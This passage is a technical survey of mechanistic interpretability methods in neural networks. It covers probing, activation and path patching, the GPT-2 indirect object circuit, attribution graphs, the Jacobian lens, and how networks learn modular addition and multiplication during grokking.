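If the model kept most of its ability, and descriptions of learned features did no better at the same total length, Cammarata would be right about which parts to use. If it failed, and adding descriptions of combinations of neurons fixed it, single neurons would be the wrong parts. Repeatedly finding later components that read a feature from a set of unrelated neurons would count against Cammarata more directly. A labelling study planned by inneratom-ai will check the 90 per cent figure, but it can't settle Hilton's objection. To settle it, someone would have to use the labels and the connections between neurons to predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

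## Finding what each part does

A label such as "active on French text" describes when a component is active, but not what the network uses it for. Finding that out takes experiments. Probes show only that information is present, ablation and activation patching show that a component affects the output, and path patching shows which connection carries the effect. To establish the component's role, researchers still need to test a prediction specific to that role.

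### Probes

A linear probe can test whether a language model represents a property such as tense. A researcher records the model's activations on past-tense and present-tense sentences, fits a weighted sum of the activations to predict tense on some of the sentences, and measures its accuracy on the rest. According to Barez and colleagues, probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations, from grammatical categories to sentence length.

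Like the readouts from the orbit networks, a successful probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Hu and colleagues cite language models that encode grammatical properties their training task doesn't require, and report that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily track how much the information matters to behaviour. In people, too, experimenters can decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. A failed probe isn't conclusive either. For example, no weighted sum of two inputs can detect whether they differ, but a network can compute this with two more units.

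### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest way to ablate a component is to set its output to zero, but zero may be an unusual value for it, and later components may rely on its normal level. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over many similar inputs. If a head outputs whichever name came earlier, averaging over sentences with different names removes the information about which name it was but keeps the information that it was a name.

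Ablation doesn't reveal which of a component's functions mattered. To complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a model has to process English, recognise the landmark and retrieve its location, and damage to any of these steps could spoil the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching lets the researcher vary one of these steps at a time. The researcher can copy activations from "The Louvre is in" to find the components that deal with the landmark, or from an Italian version of the original prompt to find those that deal with the language.

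Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a procedure with three runs. The network processes a clean prompt, then a corrupted prompt with a different answer, then the corrupted prompt again with one activation copied from the clean run. The usual measure uses logits, the scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. If LD is the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer, then

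patching effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. For example, the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. The logits below are invented for illustration.

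| Run | Logit for Mary | Logit for John | LD | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 12 | 15 | −3 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with head A patched | 13.5 | 13.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Corrupted, with head B patched | 12 | 15 | −3 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with head C patched | 11.4 | 15.6 | −4.2 | −0.2 |

Head A restores half of the difference, since (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5. Head C works against the right answer, which would be easy to miss if we measured probabilities. If we count only the two names, patching C lowers Mary's probability from about 5 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. The change is small because the probability was already near zero. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit differences partly for this reason.

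Head B may still matter. Suppose the model can answer "Mary" only if heads B and D both carry the clean information. Restoring B alone doesn't recover the answer because D is still corrupted. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run would find both heads, since corrupting either one makes the answer wrong. If either head is enough by itself, corrupting only one changes nothing, but restoring only one fixes the answer. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run therefore tests what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and copying corrupted ones into a clean run tests what is necessary to maintain it.

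### Connections and roles

Patching a component changes the input to everything after it. Path patching sends the substituted activation to only one chosen later component, and the others receive the original. Suppose head A affects the output and a later head, B, reads from A. A may act only through B, or it may act directly while B adjusts the strength of the result. Ordinary patching can't distinguish these cases, but patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only if A acts directly.

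Even a complete map of the connections would not describe the operations each part performs. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) object that many studies stop once they have located a component that affects the behaviour. They cite research on factual recall, where knowing which layers carry a fact did not mean that editing those layers would change the fact effectively. With a step-by-step account of what the layers do, researchers might have predicted this.

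### The indirect object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues, mostly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, got most of the way from identifying components to explaining their roles in one analysis. Their 2022 paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object, and John is the subject. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

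A simple procedure for the task is to list the names, discard any that appears twice and output the one that remains. The team found a circuit of 26 heads, in seven classes, that does roughly this.

| Class | Where the heads attend | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | From the word after the first "John" back to "John" | Copy information about "John" forward one place |
| Duplicate token heads | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
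| Induction heads | From the second "John" to the word after the first | Provide the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | From the last word to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | From the last word to "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | From the last word to "Mary" | Lower the score for "Mary" |
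| Backup name mover heads | From the last word to various names | Copy the name if the name movers are ablated |

The team worked backwards from the output. They made corrupted prompts by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, then patched the direct path from each head to the output. Patching any of three late heads greatly lowered the logit difference, and patching either of two others raised it.

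This showed that the three heads mattered. From the last word, they placed an average of 59 per cent of their attention on the indirect object, which suggested why. The team proposed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. If so, a head that attends more to a name should raise that name's score more, and it did, with a correlation above 0.81. The head's weights should also copy names in general. The researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name, and that name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

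The team next asked why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. They used path patching into the part of the name movers that controls what they attend to, and identified the four S-inhibition heads. These heads might pass on the name to avoid, the position to avoid, or both. Using sentences that reversed one signal but not the other, the team found that the heads pass on both and that position has the greater effect.

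They then traced the position signal to the duplicate token and induction heads. When they patched in those heads' outputs from sentences with the name's position changed, the drop was at least 88 per cent of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. With outputs from sentences that had a different name in the same position, it was less than 8 per cent. This is strong evidence that the heads pass on the name's position rather than its identity. Ablating the heads would only have shown that they matter.

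If the model works by detecting a repeated name, repeating Mary's name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the model ranked the subject, John, above Mary 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Mentioning John again instead lowered the figure to 0.4 per cent. They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

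The model kept 87 per cent of its logit difference when every head outside the circuit was held at its average. But the study did not explain what the layers of ordinary neurons do, although ablating all of them after the first layer destroys the model's ability to do the task. It also did not explain what makes the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

### Components that compensate for damage

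The team ablated all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had taken over, and the team labelled the eight most influential as backups. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in models of several families and sizes on ordinary text. Self-repair usually restores only part of the lost effect, but the amount varies greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeds the original effect.

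Some of this compensation occurs because the model divides the residual stream by its overall size just before the output, so removing one contribution can enlarge the others. Some neurons also normally cancel part of a head's contribution, and they cancel less when that contribution is removed. The negative name movers behave similarly. They lower the score of a name that earlier heads have promoted, so they lower it less once the name movers are removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair in the Mary-and-John task to two of these heads.

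Self-repair makes important components look unimportant when they are ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a study in which backup heads replaced about 70 per cent of the original effect. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 2 to the logit difference would lower it by only 0.6. Patching the direct path to the output largely avoids this problem, because later heads still receive the original activation. The backup heads are needed to explain how the model behaves after damage, but much less to explain its normal behaviour.

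### How the corrupted prompt changes the result

Zhang and Nanda repeated the search for the indirect object circuit with two kinds of corruption. One replaced the second occurrence of the repeated name with the other name in the sentence, and the other added random noise to that occurrence's representation. The two methods found different sets of heads. Under noise, one early head that helps detect repeated names appeared to harm performance, probably because noise puts the network in a state it doesn't normally encounter. The head usually attends to the first occurrence of the name, but under noise that attention largely disappeared.

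The disagreement also affects a well-known result from an earlier study, which used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family, recalls facts mainly in its early-to-middle neuron layers. When Zhang and Nanda used noise, they found a clear peak in those layers, 2 to 5 times as high as the peak they found when they swapped one landmark for another.

They recommend swaps, which keep the prompt realistic, but a swap can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If both prompts contain a repeated name, a component that detects only the repetition will have the same activation in both, so patching it will have no effect. Single-head patching with logit differences found only one of the three name movers under either kind of corruption. Wang's team needed path patching and a good deal of manual inspection to find the rest.

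### Attribution graphs

The indirect object study needed a series of experiments designed for one kind of sentence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since published a way to draw a provisional diagram for any single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

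The first step is to train a transcoder whose features can contribute to every later neuron layer as well as their own. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. Replacing all the neurons with the transcoder produces the replacement model, which is not very accurate. In a test with a smaller, 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on half the prompts. Goodfire replicated the method and reports a token accuracy of 59 per cent.

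The team then corrects the replacement model for the one prompt under study. They copy the original model's attention patterns and rescaling factors and hold them fixed. Where the features don't match the output of the real neurons, they add an error node that supplies the difference. The corrected version therefore reproduces the original output exactly, but the match is guaranteed by construction and doesn't show that the two models work in the same way.

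Freezing the attention makes it possible to divide up each feature's input as a sum. The strength of the link from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the total weight of the paths between them. To take invented numbers, if a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 2. If "capital" features contribute 1.5 and an error node 0.5, the total is 4, and the graph attributes half of it to Texas.

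Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A pruning algorithm removes those with little influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so researchers group related features by hand. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital, and together these promote "Austin". A shortcut to the answer operates alongside this two-step route.

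These findings describe the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features reduced the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features did the opposite. When the team replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer, so this is good evidence for the intermediate step. The effects on other features are weaker evidence, because the intervention fixes activations in the earlier layers, which makes some of the agreement there automatic.

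Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Frozen attention accounts for some of the failures. If a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt". Error nodes cause other failures. When Haiku refused a garbled request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace where the refusal came from.

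Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of ablating it in the real model. Predictions of an intervention's effects were reasonably good a few layers later but much worse many layers later. The graphs are therefore most useful for suggesting experiments. Other researchers have been able to make them for open models since May 2025, when Anthropic released its tools (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

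### Reading intermediate results in the J-space

In July 2026 Anthropic published a different way to look for intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation tends to make a model produce, either immediately or later. If h is the residual stream at one layer, the lens uses the table

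J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

which records how much each number in the final layer changes when a number in h changes slightly. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts, so that it reflects an activation's general tendency and not its use in one context. Multiplying h by J, and then applying the model's own final steps for turning activations into token probabilities, gives a ranked list of words. The J-space consists of the activations that one can build from a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in activations.

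When the model is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps produced the intended new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

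To check whether the "spider" direction simply contained some of the answer "8", the team compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer. The concept swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive depths, and activation patching confirmed that order.

These experiments also include an unusually clear example of information that is present but unused. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in Spanish. An empty readout doesn't show that a model lacks the information. In another test, the model broke lines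 at about the right length without any number appearing in the lens, but numbers did appear when it had to report the length.

Gurnee and colleagues also split ordinary probe directions for intermediate concepts into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer on 61 per cent of 90 prompts, while swapping the outside part did so on 28 per cent. That 28 per cent fell to 6 per cent when the team held the J-space at its original values, so most of what these probes detected had little effect on the answer by itself.

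The J-space is only part of the mechanism. Removing its most active directions at each position over a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but left sentiment classification almost unaffected. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. The same swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

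### Automated search for circuits

Patching every component and path by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Many programs remove connections with small effects until they reach the smallest circuit that still does the task. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) instead fixes the number of components and estimates which set of that size best reproduces the model's full output. It finds that a small set, mostly in early layers, can reproduce the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens. Neither kind of search determines what the components do.

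*MechRL* (2026) describes an agent that learns by trial and error which of GPT-2 small's 144 heads to ablate. Its reward is the damage to the chosen task minus the damage to general text prediction, so it gains nothing by choosing heads that all text prediction depends on. The agent trained on the indirect object task and on induction (continuing repeated sequences), and matched the best achievable score on both. On a task it had not trained on, completing Python function documentation, the best of five attempts reached 96 per cent of the best achievable score.

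The success rates are high, but the goal is narrow. The agent finds single heads whose removal does a lot of damage, and a researcher could find these by removing each of the 144 heads in turn. The agent's reward also leads it to give low priority to redundant heads, which a full account of the mechanism may need to include.

Language-model agents could in principle go further by proposing roles and designing experiments to test them, but their success is harder to measure. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows GPT-5 describing the indirect object circuit, including the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and particular head numbers. GPT-5 wrongly attributed the work to Anthropic but otherwise gave much of the published explanation. An agent built on such a model could reproduce the 2022 result from memory, so its success rate on this circuit would be weak evidence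 that it can discover circuits. A fairer test would use unpublished circuits and score the agent on whether its proposed roles predict the results of new interventions.

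## Working out the algorithm: modular arithmetic step by step

The account of the indirect object circuit explains what its attention heads do, but nobody could use it to calculate the model's scores. For a much simpler task, researchers have derived a formula for the scores from a network's weights. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. This is called addition modulo 113, and it works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock.

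Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads followed by 512 neurons to do this. The input is a, b and an equals sign, and the network produces a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. Each number has its own embedding, a list of 128 adjustable values. As with the orbit transformer's bins, nothing in the embeddings indicates at the start that 5 is next to 6. The team used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and kept the rest for testing.

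The network had memorised the training pairs after about 1,400 passes through them, but it still did badly on the test pairs. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes. Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recount that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. Since the network eventually gives correct answers for pairs it was not trained on, it must be doing more than looking up stored answers.

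### Addition as rotation

Suppose we place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the frequency k is the number of times the whole set of numbers winds around the circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Adding 113 to a number adds k full turns to its angle and leaves it at the same point, so adding angles gives the sum modulo 113.

The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, so it needs a way to get the position of a + b from those of a and b. Two school identities provide it:

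cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

To score a candidate answer c, the network uses a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so they can be ordinary output weights.

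The sum 3 + 6 modulo 7 is small enough to check by hand. With k = 1, each step around the circle is 360/7 = 51.4 degrees. The number 3 has cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434, and 6 has cosine 0.623 and sine −0.782. The identities give

cos(w(3 + 6)) = (−0.901 × 0.623) − (0.434 × −0.782) = −0.22

sin(w(3 + 6)) = (0.434 × 0.623) + (−0.901 × −0.782) = 0.97

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, which is two steps around the circle, so the answer is 2. The scores for all seven candidates are as follows.

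| Candidate c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to pick out the right answer, with a margin of 0.38 over the closest wrong answers. Adding a second frequency raises the margin to 1.6, because wrong answers that score high at one frequency score lower at the other.

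With 113 numbers, the extra frequencies matter much more. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of 113. At any one frequency, the right answer beats its closest rival by only about 0.0015. But the answer that is wrong by 8 scores −0.990 at frequency 35. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961) but low at frequency 52. The trained network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and its closest rival, the one that is wrong by 16, scores 2.6.

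Probabilities depend on differences between logits, so the smaller the margin, the more the network has to scale up its scores. To make the right answer 100 times as probable as its closest rival, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000 with one frequency, but only by about 2 with these five. Large multipliers need large weights, but the team trained the network with weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights.

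### Where the products come from

The identities require multiplying a wave in *a* by a wave in *b*, which no weighted sum can do. Attention heads can do this because they multiply the content they copy by shares of attention. In two of the four heads, the share of attention going to *a* rises and falls as a wave at one frequency, and the copied content contains waves at the same frequency, so the head's output includes the products. The other two heads mainly make the waves larger.

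Neurons can also compute the products, although less directly. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how, using networks without attention that add modulo 23. Each neuron applies max(0, x), which equals x/2 + |x|/2. Across many neurons, the x/2 terms cancel. The |x|/2 terms rise on both sides of zero, much as x² does, and squaring cos(wa) + cos(wb) gives a term 2cos(wa)cos(wb). To test this explanation, the researchers replaced max(0, x) with other functions after training. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with |x|, x² or x⁴, but fell to about 4 per cent, roughly chance, with x or x³, which have no part that is symmetric about zero.

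Each neuron also produces some unwanted waves. In these networks, most of them cancel because neurons with the same frequency have waves that start at different points, spread evenly around the circle. He and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version with squaring neurons, the scores still have false peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the peak at a + b. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the false peaks would be at 6 and 5. They don't change the answer, but we could not have predicted them from the textbook identities alone.

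### Evidence for each step

Nanda and colleagues looked for the waves in the trained network using the Fourier transform, which splits any list of 113 values into a constant and waves at frequencies 1 to 56. In the embeddings, only six frequencies had much strength, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five of them. A random embedding would contain roughly equal amounts of all 56.

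They next checked for the products. At frequency 14, one weighted sum of the neurons' activations came out as

44.6cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6sin(wa)sin(wb).

The identity for cos(w(a + b)) requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. The team found ten such sums, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and the predicted wave explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in each. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, the expected formula, made of waves at a single frequency and their products, explained more than 85 per cent of the variance.

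The weights from the neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of cos(wc) and sin(wc) at the five frequencies. A sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) explains 95 per cent of the variance in the logits.

To find out whether the network needs these waves, the team replaced or removed parts of the calculation.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
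| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the logits with the fitted sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Remove the ten wave directions from the neurons' activations | 5.27 |

Guessing at random among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than chance without the ten directions. Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss significantly, but removing any other frequency did not. This is strong evidence for the formula, because it predicted in advance which removals would matter.

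The table also shows that the formula performs slightly better than the network. The network's remaining activity, including that of the other 79 neurons, makes its answers a little less certain, and the formula leaves this activity out. The formula therefore explains very well how the network gets the right answer, but does not fully explain the network's errors.

Four more training runs produced the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies, which differed from run to run. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that similar waves appear in quite different networks, including recurrent ones. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to add modulo 23, with pictures of the letters A to W standing for the numbers. Between its attention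 and its neurons, they found the products that the identities require. Some networks combine the waves differently, using what is known as the "pizza" algorithm. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that showing that waves can solve the task does not explain why training finds them.

### What happens during grokking

Once they knew the formula, Nanda and colleagues could use two measurements to track how it developed during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits, so it falls as the general solution improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network starts to rely on those frequencies for pairs it had memorised.

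For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using the key frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, but accuracy on the test pairs barely changed. The network was building the general solution while its memorised answers still interfered. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the weights shrank sharply, the memorised part faded and the test loss dropped. Test accuracy jumped only in this last period, after the network had been gradually building the general solution.

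Weight decay seems to drive this change, since these networks did not grok without it or a similar pressure. The general solution needs smaller weights than memorising the answers does, so once the network has learned it, weight decay penalises it less. Barez and colleagues note that this explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training on a much smaller set of examples.

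He and colleagues report that the general solution began to form earlier. In their networks, the waves were already growing during memorisation, with many frequencies mixed together in each neuron. Weight decay later removed all but the strongest. The difference may be partly due to measurement, because restricted loss measures only how the frequencies used by the finished network affect the logits.

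Grokking does not require neural networks or gradient descent. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) found the same jump in test accuracy in kernel machines, which predict from weighted similarities to the training examples. Their method repeatedly fits the training data exactly, identifies the combinations of inputs that most affect the predictions, and rescales the inputs accordingly. Training error was zero in every round, but test accuracy stayed near zero for several rounds before rising quickly to 100 per cent. Meanwhile, the combinations the method identified moved steadily towards the pattern needed for modular addition.

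### How the wrong basis hides a solution

The evidence for the addition algorithm depended on describing the network in waves over the numbers 0 to 112. For multiplication, this description makes a simple solution look complicated. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) applied the same Fourier transform to transformers that had grokked modular multiplication. There was no small set of key frequencies, and the embedding "employs all the frequencies equally".

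*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that this density came from the transform. Ordinary logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and discrete logarithms do the same for whole numbers modulo a prime. For example, the powers of 3 modulo 7 include every number except 0, which makes 3 a generator. The discrete logarithm of a number is then the exponent to which 3 must be raised, modulo 7, to give that number.

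| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Wave with one cycle | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

To multiply 2 by 4, we look up their logarithms, 2 and 4, and add them to get 6. The powers repeat after six steps, so 6 counts as 0, and the number with logarithm 0 is 1. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 2 × 4 = 8, which is 1 modulo 7. A network that maps each number to its logarithm can therefore multiply with the rotation method, using a circle of six positions.

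The last row shows why the earlier analysis missed this. Its values form a smooth wave when ordered by logarithm, but in the usual order from 1 to 6 they are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1, which looks irregular. Number theory predicts the flat spectrum, because a wave in the discrete logarithm, counting its sine and cosine together, has the same strength at every nonzero ordinary frequency. The earlier analysis correctly found that multiplication uses all frequencies, but this was little evidence of how complex the algorithm was.

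Nguyen trained the same kind of transformer as Nanda's on multiplication modulo 113, leaving out zero, and analysed its frequencies twice, with the numbers in their usual order and in logarithmic order. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 for an even spread and approaches 1 when a few frequencies dominate, was 0.07 in the usual order and 0.58 in logarithmic order, where frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56 stood out. In logarithmic order, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85 per cent of their strength at a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order.

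The rules of multiplication fixed the order in which Nguyen arranged the numbers, apart from the choice of generator, and a different generator only renumbers the frequencies. This matters because an analyst with enough freedom to reorder the numbers could make almost anything look like a wave. However, the paper reports no ablations, so its evidence that the network uses the waves is weaker than Nanda's. Removing frequency 47 would be a good test. A number and its negative (c and 113 − c) have logarithms 56 apart, so the other three frequencies (2, 8 and 56), which are all even, give them the same score. Only frequency 47 can distinguish them, so if the explanation is right, removing it should make the network confuse answers with their negatives.

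In follow-up experiments, Nguyen found the same kind of solution for ten primes, and in about 80 per cent of training runs for the prime 113. It is unclear what the remaining runs do. Mallinar and colleagues had already used discrete logarithms in 2024 to uncover structure in kernel machines and simpler networks trained on multiplication. Nguyen's contribution was to connect the idea to the transformers whose spectrum had looked dense.

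The choice of basis also affects when a solution seems to appear. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, trained 60 transformers on multiplication and measured how many hidden units shared the same strongest frequency. In all 60, this measure passed a fixed threshold earlier in logarithmic order than in the usual order or random orders. Part of the lead was an artefact, because untrained networks already scored higher in logarithmic order. When Sivasankar required the same rise above the untrained level in every order, logarithmic order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks at each of three primes.

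Sivasankar also withdrew an earlier claim that such a signal was a causal precursor of grokking. In every run that grokked, memorisation came before grokking, and usually before the signal too, so a change in a measure before grokking does not show that the measure has detected the general solution.

### A reconstruction that outperforms the network

For Nanda's transformer, the formula and the network were both almost perfect, so it was easy to treat the formula as a description of the network. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) built similar formulas from networks that fail. These networks have one layer of 256 neurons and no attention, and were trained to add modulo 97. In the hardest condition, Swaroop gave 30 per cent of the examples wrong labels. The networks never grokked, and their final accuracy on unseen pairs was 0.40 per cent, below the 1 per cent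 expected from guessing.

Swaroop then took four numbers from each neuron: the strongest frequency in its input weights, and the phases, or starting points, of the waves in its weights from a, from b and to the outputs. Swaroop discarded everything else and built new networks from ideal waves with those frequencies and phases, all of the same height. The new networks averaged 95.8 per cent.

Applying the procedure to random weights gave about 1 per cent, so the result depends on the trained weights, and in particular on how their phases are related. If a neuron is most active when a and b are at particular angles, its output weights should favour the answer at the sum of those angles, so the output phase must equal the sum of the two input phases. In the trained networks, the neurons with the clearest waves followed this rule almost exactly, even when 30 per cent of the training labels were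 wrong. Reconstruction also worked on networks trained without wrong labels, at the point when they had just memorised their examples. These networks got none of the unseen pairs right, but their reconstructions got 85 per cent.

Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. The results do show that the weights contain most of the information needed for addition long before the network can use it on new pairs. But the 95.8 per cent is the accuracy of the reconstruction, while the network itself is right on only 0.4 per cent of unseen pairs. The two can give the same answer on at most 4.6 per cent of those pairs, which is the 0.4 per cent the network gets right plus the 4.2 per cent the reconstruction gets wrong, so the reconstruction is almost entirely wrong about how these networks behave on unseen pairs.

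Some of the reconstruction's success comes from Swaroop's choices. Swaroop gave every wave the same height, so faint waves count as much as strong ones, and discarded everything else, which completes a cleanup that training had left unfinished. When Swaroop brought the reconstruction closer to the real weights by keeping the networks' own heights and biases, results for finished networks were similar, but accuracy for networks that had just finished memorising fell from 67–86 per cent to 37–63 per cent.

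High accuracy is also weak evidence that a reconstruction has the details right. The input weights in these networks look like square waves, which switch abruptly between a high and a low value, rather than the smooth waves in Nanda's transformer. But when 30 per cent of the labels were wrong, reconstructions with smooth input waves scored 94.3 per cent, almost as high as those with square ones. Reconstruction can also fail on a network that works. Swaroop trained networks whose neurons used the S-shaped function tanh, and they reached 99.6 per cent, but their reconstructions scored less than 1 per cent. Many of their neurons had output waves half a turn away from where the template placed them.

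Interference from memorised answers probably explains why the noisy networks do so badly. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) write in *A Toy Model of Universality* that noise from the memorised solution heavily hampers the general one until cleanup. He et al. likewise saw accuracy on unseen pairs fall from 5 per cent to zero as their networks memorised. Cleanup may never finish when the training data contains wrong labels, because a network that dropped its memorised answers would no longer reproduce those labels.

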